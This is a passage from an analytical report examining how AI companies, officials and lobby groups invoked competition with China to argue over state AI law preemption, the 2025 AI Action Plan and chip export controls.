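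Google's reasons were mostly domestic. It argued that different state laws would slow development, that copyright exceptions help scientists search the literature, and that negotiating with rights holders is slow and unpredictable. It also wrote that the United States was in "a global AI competition" and that policy would determine the outcome, but it did not use that competition to justify each request.

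Google's one specific claim about China had better support than almost anything in OpenAI's submission. Google wanted to keep a procedure for challenging patents that the patent office had granted by mistake, because foreign owners could use such patents to block American companies. It cited a data firm's figure, which readers could check, that American patents granted to Chinese owners had risen by more than 30% in a year. The figure covers all technologies, so it shows little about AI, and Google did not say how many of the patents had been granted by mistake.

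Meta used China mainly to defend open-weight models. In the passages that Platformer quotes, the company called such models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and warned that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard for the world. That is a reasonable prediction about what developers abroad would do without access to American models. But open models can also help China's military. Researchers had already used Meta's Llama to build applications for it, and Platformer notes that Meta did not mention this.

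Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models even though Washington never imposed the controls that Meta feared. Fortune reports that Meta built a proprietary model, Muse Spark, before returning to open releases in August 2026. American companies' commercial decisions seem to have done more than any rule to give China that lead.

As of 17 March, Microsoft had not published its full submission and had instead put out a blog post by its president, Brad Smith (Fortune, 2025). In the post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (Microsoft, 2025), Smith attacked a Biden rule that capped chip sales to most countries. He wrote that customers in those countries were worried about supply and would have to turn elsewhere, which would make the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". His argument holds only if Chinese suppliers have enough chips to sell abroad.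 Microsoft also had money at stake, since it could spend almost half of its $80 billion on projects outside the United States.

Andreessen Horowitz spoke for "Little Tech", its name for start-ups. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) asked for federal rather than state rules on AI models, and for laws that punish harmful uses of AI without regulating its development. They wrote that R1 had shown how "failing to prioritize competitiveness" may let other countries catch up. Like David Sacks in January, they mistook evidence that a Chinese company had nearly caught up for evidence that American policy was the reason.

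Ramaswamy and his colleagues also claimed that the Chinese government had given Chinese companies an advantage by supporting jobs for AI labellers, the workers who prepare training data. This claim is much more specific than most in the submissions. They gave no source for it in their summary, but someone could check whether such a program existed and what it achieved. Their main argument does not depend on China, because a start-up with no lawyer on its staff will struggle with complicated rules whoever its competitors are.

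### Submissions that relied less on the race

Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used site for sharing AI models, argued for openness on other grounds, saying that open and collaborative development would best drive "performance, adoption, and security" (Hugging Face, 2025). VentureBeat contrasted this with OpenAI's emphasis on speed and competitive advantage, and wrote that OpenAI's approach might win if worries about China dominated the debate. Hugging Face had a commercial interest too, since its business depends on people sharing models.

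The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made two main points in its comment, neither of which depended on China. Its analyst warned that government efforts to remove ideological bias from AI could stifle experimentation, and that Trump's new tariffs worked against his own goal of American leadership. Tariffs raise the price of the imported servers and electrical equipment that data centres need, so they are a useful test of how seriously the government took the race. A government that put AI leadership above everything else would presumably have exempted all of this equipment.

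The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, accepted that there was a race but opposed export controls, arguing that they hurt American companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress" (quoted in Just Security). It wanted the United States instead to strengthen American AI and compete harder for customers in places such as Africa, where it thought the country was losing ground.

Nonprofits that don't sell AI models also cited competition with China. The Center for Democracy and Technology, CNAS and CSET all argued that the United States had to stay at the frontier of open models, or China could use its own to spread authoritarian values. CNAS also made an unusual proposal, suggesting that the United States quickly release versions of Chinese open models with the hidden censorship removed.

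### The wish-list thesis

Transformer's history of the story of an AI race with China draws on a paper it described as forthcoming, which the article's author co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. They argue that the technology industry used this story to push for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. OpenAI's submission is one of their main examples. Transformer calls beating China an "all-purpose catchphrase" used to justify every item on the company's policy wish list.

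Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre that employs the article's author. The foundation works on catastrophic risks, has close links with Anthropic, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. It also funded CSET and RAND, which helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on chips. These ties could make Transformer harder on companies that oppose AI regulation and gentler on supporters of chip controls. Its account is more credible because it includes Anthropic, CSET and RAND in the same story and names its funder's part in it.

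The timing of the requests supports the thesis. Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had been lobbying for before DeepSeek was widely known. Lehane largely confirmed this for OpenAI, writing that his proposals came from the company's Economic Blueprint or, in the case of copyright, updated it. OpenAI first published the Blueprint a week before R1's release, so R1 cannot have been the original reason for most of the requests, though a more general worry about China could have been.

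The requests also fit the companies' commercial interests. Microsoft wanted to sell computing to more countries, Meta wanted to keep publishing its models, and Andreessen Horowitz wanted fewer burdens on the start-ups it invests in. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chips, which it does not sell and which its Chinese competitors need. If these companies had started from the danger of China and worked out a response, some of them should have arrived at policies that would cost them money. The submissions contain a few such proposals. Anthropic said the government should require companies like itself to test their models if evidence showed critical risks, and Lehane suggested making AI companies provide computing power to public universities, though he did not connect this to China.

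None of this shows that the companies were insincere. Transformer itself accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". People who think chip controls are vital may choose to work at Anthropic, and people who think open models are vital may prefer Meta, so one would expect a company's stated beliefs to match its interests whether or not they are sincere. A lobbyist can also believe in several reasons for a policy and lead with the one the White House most wants to hear.

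It is easier to judge how much the requests depended on China, because different companies asked for the same things for different reasons:

| Request | Argued with China as a reason | Argued without naming China |
|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state laws | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz | Google |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI | Google, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Easier chip exports to third countries | OpenAI, Microsoft | Google |
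| More power and faster permits | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google |
| Faster government purchasing | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google |
| Tighter limits on chips for China | OpenAI, Anthropic | None |

Five of the six requests could be argued for without mentioning China, and some of those arguments are good. Platformer scorned the copyright argument but found the suggestions on energy, chip controls and better public services sensible. According to Lehane, power lines in the United States can take ten years or more to complete. Such delays are a problem for anyone who wants to build a factory or a wind farm. An official could have granted the request for faster permits on those grounds, without considering anything OpenAI wrote about the Chinese Communist Party.

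The same official would have had a harder time with the request about state laws. Google's domestic case for a single federal standard is reasonable, but it has to be weighed against the domestic case for state laws, which protect people from harms that Congress has not addressed. Adding China makes the choice look like a matter of national survival. Justifying that would require showing that state laws slow American companies enough to change which country leads, and none of the developers tried to estimate this.

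## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the campaign to override state laws

Trump launched the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, four months after the developers sent in submissions they hoped would shape it. The plan carried the heading "Winning the Race". Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed it, and they began by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

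They did not name the other competitors in that statement. In 23 pages, they named China in only three places:

| Page | What the officials wrote about China | Kind of claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The government should test Chinese frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish results as appropriate | Intent, by implication | None yet; they asked for tests |
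| 14 | China has "rapidly built out their grid", while American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s | Capability | Assertion |
| 20 | Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies": Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance | Intent | Assertion |

None of the plan's 30 footnotes supports a claim about China. They cite laws, executive orders, a speech by Vice President JD Vance and other government documents.

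Still, the claims are fairly well supported. China has expanded its power supply rapidly. The American half of that comparison is wrong if it refers to electricity, since American power stations generate about twice as much as they did in the mid-1970s, though output barely grew between the mid-2000s and the early 2020s. On standards, the *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and other Chinese companies were proposing rules for facial recognition at a United Nations agency. In September 2025, the government's testers at CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models.

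Elsewhere the Action Plan referred to "adversaries" and "rivals" without naming any. It said adversaries had "raced ahead of us" in collecting scientific data but gave no figures. It also called for intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, regular comparisons of how widely each side's security agencies use AI, and an assessment of "the state of international AI competition". The White House declared a race without publishing such evidence, which the Commission could also have used when it called for an AGI program.

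### Where the race ends

The officials said that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. They wanted American technology to become the world's "gold standard", with allies building on American chips, models and applications.

The plan does not mention AGI. At the launch, Trump introduced Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who had said China was racing towards it, as a future under secretary of state. But while the Commission's race would end when somebody built AGI, the White House described something closer to a contest for market share, in which this year's leader can fall behind next year. The officials wrote that the main obstacle to getting the full benefit of AI was slow adoption, especially in large organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models. Jeffrey Ding had made much the same argument about earlier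 technologies.

Treating the race as a competition for users makes the claim about China's intent much easier to support. There was little evidence that Beijing was racing to AGI, but its AI+ policy is strong evidence that it wants Chinese AI to be widely used. Losing a race for users is also less serious, because a country can win back customers it has lost to a competitor.

The officials described the United States as the global leader in data centre construction, chip performance and models, so on most of their own measures it was already winning. Trump set a harder standard in a statement at the front of the plan, calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The United States can't meet that standard while China has AI good enough to compete, so almost any Chinese progress would count as a setback.

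The weakest claim is that the country with the largest ecosystem will set the world's standards. Two months earlier, Brad Smith of Microsoft had told senators that most American companies of any size follow European privacy law even in the United States, because Europe passed such a law and Congress did not. Europe gained this influence without a technology industry to match America's. At the launch, Trump similarly warned that strict foreign rules could force American companies to "cater to the toughest country". If both men were right, a large market with strict rules can set standards for foreign companies. The size of an industry may matter more for technical standards, such as the way AI programs exchange data.

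### What the developers got

Most of the requests from March appear in the plan in some form:

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More power and faster permits | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Adopted, but without Anthropic's 50-gigawatt target or OpenAI's proposed law on power lines |
| Easier exports to third countries | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | Adopted, as packages of American chips, models and software |
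| Support for open models | Meta, Hugging Face | Adopted; each developer decides whether to release its models |
| Faster government purchasing | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Adopted in general terms, with a new condition that models be free of "top-down ideological bias" |
| Government testing of powerful models | Anthropic | Adopted, in partnership with developers |
| Tighter limits on chips for China | OpenAI, Anthropic | Partly adopted: stricter enforcement, and new controls on parts for chip-making machines |
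| Federal override of state laws | OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Partly adopted, through conditions on federal money |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Left out |

Trump took up the missing request himself in his launch speech, transcribed in Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*. He said that nobody could run a successful AI program while paying for every article or book it learned from, and added, "China's not doing it". Chris Lehane had made the same argument, and Trump offered no more support for it. Immediately afterward, Trump said that the United States was leading China "very, very substantially", at a time when American developers were already facing lawsuits over their training data. If they could build such a lead without a settled right to use the data, lacking that right did not mean the race was over.

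Trump's July remarks did not change the law, and in December he seemed to move the other way. In an executive order on state AI laws, he wrote that a national framework should ensure that "copyrights are respected". He did not explain how this fits with his earlier remarks, and both sides of the copyright dispute could cite the phrase as support.

Goldman (2025) gave a common verdict on the plan in her title, *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*. The American Presidency Project reproduces praise for the plan from the chip designer Arm, the software company Box and the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large employers. This praise shows that they liked the plan, but not that they caused it.

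A policy may match a company's request for several reasons. The White House may have already agreed with the companies. Trump signed his order to remove barriers to AI in January, and Vance attacked "onerous regulation" in Paris in February, before the March deadline for submissions. The companies could have read those statements and asked for what they expected to get. Other people also wanted the same things. Microsoft lobbied against Biden's caps on chip exports, but so did Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. Trump had already decided to drop the caps by May.

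The table contains no passage copied from a submission and no unusual proposal that only one company had made, either of which would be better evidence of influence. The condition about ideological bias and the omission of copyright show that the White House did not simply accept the industry's list. Trump's speech is more suggestive of influence. He told the executives in the room that copyright was "a big thing that you're working on right now", so he at least knew what they wanted.

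### The Senate hearing of May 2025

By then the fight over state laws was well under way. On 8 May, Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". According to the committee's notice, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), senators would examine how, and apparently not whether, removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation and "secure U.S. dominance".

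Cruz told the witnesses that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The claim about 2030 matches the State Council's 2017 plan, which he did not cite. Afterwards, he called the consequences of losing "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

His evidence about regulation came from Europe. He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, that America's was now more than 50% larger, and that technology and shale energy explained nearly all of the difference. He also cited a European report that blamed regulation for EU companies' small share of AI start-up funding. This is a reasonable warning about European rules, but it is hard to use in an argument about China, whose developers were catching up under heavier rules than America's.

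Cruz was wrong about two of his precedents. He praised Congress for passing a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998, but the original moratorium lasted three years and later Congresses extended it. The moratorium also covered only certain taxes and left states free to enforce their other laws online. He also said California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature passed it and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

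Senator Cynthia Lummis said the American lead over China was shrinking to about six months. Senator Eric Schmitt thought China was perhaps two to six months behind in language models and a couple of years behind in chips. Sam Altman said the lead was hard to tell, but "not a huge amount of time". None of them gave a source, though the figures for models are close to researchers' published estimates. Eleven weeks later, Trump called the lead very substantial. So supporters of a single federal standard argued that state laws might lose the United States its lead, whether they described that lead as narrow or wide.

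When Lummis asked Altman how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness, he replied, "I think it would be quite bad", and added that he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of regulations. When Cruz asked about requiring government approval before release, Altman called it "disastrous". Two years earlier he had asked the Senate to license the most capable models, and Lima-Strong noted the marked shift in *Transcript* (2025). Altman told the senators that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he "learned more about how the world works". A company that expects Chinese competitors has good reason to worry about rules that bind only Americans, but so does a company that has grown and has more to lose.

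Altman gave one concrete example of the harm rules can do. He said OpenAI's new features often reach the European Union late because of the process a model must go through there. The delay hurts European users, but it did not stop OpenAI from building the features or selling them elsewhere, so it is weak evidence that such rules slow down a country's best developers.

Michael Intrator, whose company CoreWeave rents out computing power, worried that expensive data centres could get stuck in a state with unfriendly rules. Smith, however, told the senators that Microsoft could usually get its state and local permits in six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months. Congress could speed up the federal permit without overriding any state AI laws.

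### Opponents who also wanted to win

Some of the best objections at the hearing came from senators who accepted that there was a race. Cantwell wanted to "win against China" and thought federal technical standards would help American companies move faster, as shared standards had done for the internet. When asked, Smith, Intrator and Lisa Su of the chip company AMD said the United States needed NIST, its standards agency, to set them. Altman said this could be helpful but was not needed. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, argued that other countries would write their own rules if the United States had none to offer. Smith largely agreed, saying "You must do something", though he preferred a light approach.

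If the race is partly about who sets the world's standards, a country with no standards of its own starts at a disadvantage. This is a problem for anyone who wants to remove state laws before Congress has written a federal one. Cruz answered that "standards" is often a code word for regulation, and that Europe had ruined its technology industry through regulation.

Other senators thought Washington was doing more damage than the states. Tammy Duckworth called planned cuts to national laboratories "self-sabotaging", and Ben Ray Luján warned that smaller research budgets would destroy the country's competitive advantage. They had a political interest in blaming Trump, as Cruz did in blaming Biden. But all the witnesses praised the laboratories, and Smith called such research the foundation of American technological leadership.

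### The ten-year ban

Later in May, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ban on state AI laws. Tuquero (2025) reports that the 450-word section would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing any law limiting or restricting AI. Supporters said that a patchwork of state laws stifled innovation and made it harder to compete with China. They usually cited the number of state bills as evidence, as OpenAI had in its submission.

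The ban was also far broader than the worry about China required. For example, a state law against using AI to make fake pornography of a schoolgirl has no bearing on which country builds the best model. Supporters added exceptions for some general laws, but the dispute over what those exceptions covered continued until the end.

In the Senate, Cruz made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules on what a budget bill may contain. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with him to shorten the ban to five years and add more exceptions, then withdrew her support because she feared it would let technology companies exploit children, musicians and conservatives. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI* (2025) attributes the ban's failure to her hesitation. Seventeen Republican governors had also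 written to oppose the ban. They supported the rest of Trump's bill but thought states should be able to protect their own residents.

Dario Amodei, who wanted tighter chip controls to keep the United States ahead of China, opposed the ban in *The New York Times* that June. He called it too blunt for a technology changing so quickly, and argued that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He proposed a federal rule requiring developers to disclose how they test their models. Anthropic could probably comply more easily than most developers, since it already published much of this information. His position shows, however, that someone can accept nearly every claim about China and still oppose blocking state laws.

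On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed, and many of his colleagues would presumably have accepted the compromise if Blackburn had kept to it. Supporters tried to include the ban in the annual defence bill that autumn, but Congress declined again, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

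### The clause about federal money

Three weeks after the vote, the White House put a weaker version of the idea into the Action Plan. The plan said federal agencies that fund AI should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. It also said the Federal Communications Commission should look into whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's work. But it said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

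The AI Action Plan's clause on state laws did not specify which laws are prudent or mention China. It argued that companies must be free of red tape "to maintain global leadership in AI". The clause also left agencies with difficult legal questions. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025) expected challenges over which funds the administration withheld and how agencies claimed the power to override states. If Congress has set the terms of a grant, an agency may not be free to add new ones.

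Trump was much blunter in his speech. "You can't have one state holding you up", he told the executives, and he asked for one federal standard to replace all the others. He argued that with 50 sets of laws, the most restrictive state would effectively rule the whole country. This argument has some merit, since a company that offers one chatbot nationwide may find it easiest to follow the strictest law everywhere. But its costs would then depend more on how strict that law is than on how many states have passed one. The number of states matters when their laws conflict or each state requires its own paperwork.

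### Advertisements and campaign money

The industry had already taken the China argument to voters. In 2024, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that had received $38 million from Meta a few years earlier, spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. Between 6 million and 7.5 million people saw them. In one ad, the group called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", but it did not specify which bills it meant.

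Unlike most people who made the argument, the group offered some evidence. Its letter for supporters to send to Congress said that "China is already accelerating its lead" in AI patent filings. China did lead in generative AI, with more than 38,000 inventions from 2014 to 2023 against about 6,300 American ones, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization. But Chinese models were still behind American ones at the end of that period, so patents are a poor guide to who has the best AI. They are even less useful for judging the effect of regulation, because China built up its patent lead while regulating AI more heavily than the United States did.

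The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, also told Transformer that China had a "$1.4 trillion dollar plan" to replace the United States as the world's technology leader. He probably meant a 2020 estimate of what Chinese governments and companies would spend over six years on new infrastructure, including mobile networks, cameras and sensors as well as AI. Kelly misdescribed a real figure, as Alexandr Wang did when he claimed a threefold spending gap.

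Much larger sums followed in 2025. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited money), started that August with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that the super PAC planned to spend tens of millions on the 2026 midterm elections, while its offshoot, Build American AI, would run advertisements for federal rather than state rules. The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill that would make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The group's leaders said that laws like his would give China a chance to win the AI race. They did not explain how writing a safety plan would slow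 a company enough to have that effect.

Meta set up a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, to support friendly candidates for state office in both parties. Meta also put tens of millions of dollars into it, at least a hundred times what American Edge had spent on its Facebook campaign. According to Engadget's *Meta to launch national super PAC against AI regulation*, Meta thought the more than 1,000 AI proposals before state legislatures that year could hurt America in its race with China.

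### The executive order of December 2025

Congress had now refused twice to override state laws, so Trump acted alone. On 11 December he signed an executive order against the state AI laws he considered most onerous. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, and that to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He did not name China or offer any evidence about it.

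He then gave three reasons for acting against state laws, none of which depends on competition with China. The first, a sensible one, was that 50 different systems are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. The second was that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models. His example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he thought might force models to give false answers. The third was that some states regulate business beyond their borders.

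A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump looked for other ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the onerous ones. States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies would consider making some grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
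- Two federal commissions would consider whether existing federal powers override some state rules.
- White House advisers would draft a law for Congress to override the rest, but would leave alone child safety, most rules on data centres, and the states' own use of AI.

A November draft did not include the exception for child safety, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025). The exception addressed one of Blackburn's objections to the ten-year ban.

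At the signing, Trump and Cruz talked about China far more openly than Trump had in the text of the order. ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025) reports that Trump said "there's only going to be one winner" and that China's central government gives companies a single place to go for approval. NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025) quotes him as saying "China is unified because they have one vote and that's President Xi". SiliconANGLE (2025) reports Cruz's claim that whichever country wins, "the values of that country will affect all of AI".

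Tests give Cruz's claim some support, since they found that DeepSeek's models repeat Communist Party positions. But anyone can modify an open-weight model, and Smith told the May hearing that Microsoft had changed DeepSeek's model to remove what he called harmful side effects. A Chinese lead in models would therefore not necessarily spread Chinese values everywhere.

Trump's comparison with China weakens his argument. If Chinese companies must get government approval, they face a requirement that American companies do not. He warned that AI investment would be impossible if companies "had to get 50 different approvals from 50 different states", but no state required a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The laws ClickOrlando lists, in Colorado, California, Utah and Texas, set some AI rules across the private sector, including requirements for more transparency and limits on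 collecting certain personal information. Trump may have been thinking of the permits companies need for data centres. If so, the order was a poor remedy, because his advisers were to leave most state rules on data centres in place.

David Sacks said that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and had already passed over 100. Hendrix calls the first figure disputed. Even by Sacks's count, only about one bill in ten had become law, and many state AI laws deal with matters such as election deepfakes or a government's own use of AI. The laws that apply to the training and release of models are a better measure of how states affect American developers, and there are far fewer of them.

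Opponents objected mainly to the loss of protection at home. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said that Trump was displacing states from their role in keeping AI safe and free of discrimination. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the order a reward to large technology companies. Neither disputed the claims about China in these statements, though nobody had shown that the state laws would change who wins the AI race.

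### State laws in late 2026

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and state laws have continued to take effect since. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. In *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), The Paypers reported that the act would take effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour limit for reporting, and that New York had already opened registration for developers. This suggests that Congress had not overridden the law. An Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

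Supporters of a federal override are still pursuing one. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a draft bill from Anthropic would override some state laws, and that the company had promised to change the wording after safety advocates complained. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

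California's SB 53 has been in effect for most of a year, and the best Chinese models remain about eight or nine months behind American ones, roughly the same gap as before. The law is mild, so this is little evidence of what a stricter one would do. But it is the kind of law that the super PACs and the White House warned about, and so far there is no sign that it has helped China catch up.

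## Chip sales to China: one argument, opposite demands

Both sides in the dispute over chip sales argued that their position would help the United States beat China, whereas most people who used that argument in the dispute over state AI laws wanted fewer rules. In 2025, Anthropic asked the government to keep advanced chips out of China so that the United States would win, and Nvidia asked for permission to sell them there for the same reason. The Trump administration sided with each company at different times that year.

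Anthropic's case for restricting sales runs like this:

1. Chinese developers have talent and money, and compute is what mainly holds them back.
2. China cannot make enough good chips of its own.
3. Each advanced chip sold to China therefore narrows the American lead.
4. AI may soon be so powerful that the leader gains a lasting advantage.

Nvidia and David Sacks had a different case for selling:

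1. Chinese companies will get chips from someone.
2. If Nvidia cannot supply them, Huawei will, and it will gain money for research and programmers who write software for its chips.
3. Huawei will then sell to the rest of the world.
4. The winner is the country whose technology everyone uses.

Transformer quotes Sacks's version of the last step, that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". Both sides could be right about Huawei over different periods. Someone who expects AGI in two years will care about the chips China has now, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades will worry more about what Huawei becomes.

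They also disagree about whether Huawei's sales are limited by how many chips it can make or by competition from Nvidia. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese companies want three million chips in a year and Huawei can make only one million. Huawei would sell all of them with or without Nvidia in the market, so a ban on Nvidia's sales would deprive China of up to two million chips without increasing the number Huawei sells that year. Huawei could still charge more and invest the extra profit. But if Huawei could easily make three million, the ban would let it take the whole market.

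### The three-tier rule and the H20

The Biden administration announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule extended chip controls to most of the world, partly to stop China from getting chips through other countries. The fact sheet from the White House (2025) gives the main terms:

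| Tier | Countries | Limits on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies and partners | None |
| 2 | Most others | About 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement; more for approved companies |
| 3 | China and other adversaries | Existing bans stay |

Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap. An approved company from a second-tier country could buy up to 320,000 over two years.

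Biden's officials said the world's AI should run "on American rails", a goal very close to Sacks's. They thought the United States could reach that goal while rationing chips, but Nvidia thought rationing would prevent it. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that Nvidia had over 80% of the market for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, and that the caps covered Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel.

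Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that his industry was being pushed out of China and that the rule would force it to "retreat from the rest of the world". This was an exaggeration, since the rule set no limit on sales to 18 of America's closest partners and allowed large sales elsewhere. His argument was stronger for countries near their caps, which might turn to Huawei if it had chips to sell.

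Anthropic wanted the rule kept and tightened. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent on 29 April, the company asked for the limit on exempt orders to be set below 1,700 chips, which would cost roughly $40 million. It had a strong reason, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of the same generation, and two orders just under the limit could have supplied a similar cluster without review.

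Anthropic also wanted the caps because they would push companies to build data centres in the United States rather than abroad, a concern it had already raised in March. This part of its case had little to do with China. Building at home might be good industrial policy, but a data centre in a friendly country reduces China's disadvantage only if Chinese developers can use it or take its chips.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration had restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just within the limits of October 2023. The H20 calculates at about a seventh of the H100's speed, but its fast memory access makes it good at running finished models. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reports that in March Anthropic called the lack of controls on the chip a "loophole". On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell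 the H20 to China. According to a stock market filing by Nvidia (2025), the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

For the quarter to 27 April, Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion and a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it no longer needed because of the restriction. China had supplied 13% of its revenue in 2024.

The Commerce Department withdrew the three-tier rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, wrote that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau promised a replacement and said its actions would "maintain global AI dominance".

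The bureau also targeted Huawei's customers. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would break American rules. The press release on the bureau's website warns only of the "risks" of using them.

### Baby bumps, lobsters and real smuggling

On 30 April, Anthropic summarised its comment in a public post, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). Anthropic wrote that smugglers had evaded export controls by hiding processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packing GPUs with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate and not tell "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" (Nolan, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, 2025). Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to use regulators to win in AI. Anthropic stood by its submission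 and said national security mattered more than any company's interests.

Both stories have a real case behind them, but neither case involved AI chips:

- In 2022, Chinese authorities reportedly caught a woman who was pretending to be pregnant and carrying hundreds of Intel Alder Lake processors, as HotHardware's *Catch Of The Day* recounts. These are chips for ordinary personal computers.
- On 28 April 2023, officers stopped a car at the bridge from Hong Kong to Zhuhai and Macao. They found 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 display cards, worth about HK$600,000 (US$77,000) together, according to Hong Kong Customs (2023). PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* identifies the cards as Nvidia Quadro K2200s, a model about ten years old.

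The American controls on AI chips were not aimed at either product, and the smugglers were probably avoiding import taxes.

Anthropic's longer submission has a similar problem. It describes a "major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million, to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. That is about $226 a chip, whereas Anthropic's own figures put an H100 at about $23,500, so the smuggled chips were not the kind at issue.

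Anthropic's other evidence was better. Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million that may have held Nvidia chips. Anthropic wrote that prosecutors alleged a scheme to get the servers to DeepSeek. That went too far, since Singapore's home affairs minister had said the servers went to Malaysia and that he did not know whether they had gone further. Anthropic also cited reporting by The Information that several smuggling networks had made deals worth over $100 million each.

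On 17 May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrongly said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He argued that a Grace Blackwell system, Nvidia's newest product, weighs nearly two tons and will not fit in a backpack. But a smuggler with false paperwork can ship two tons by plane, and older chips come in much smaller servers.

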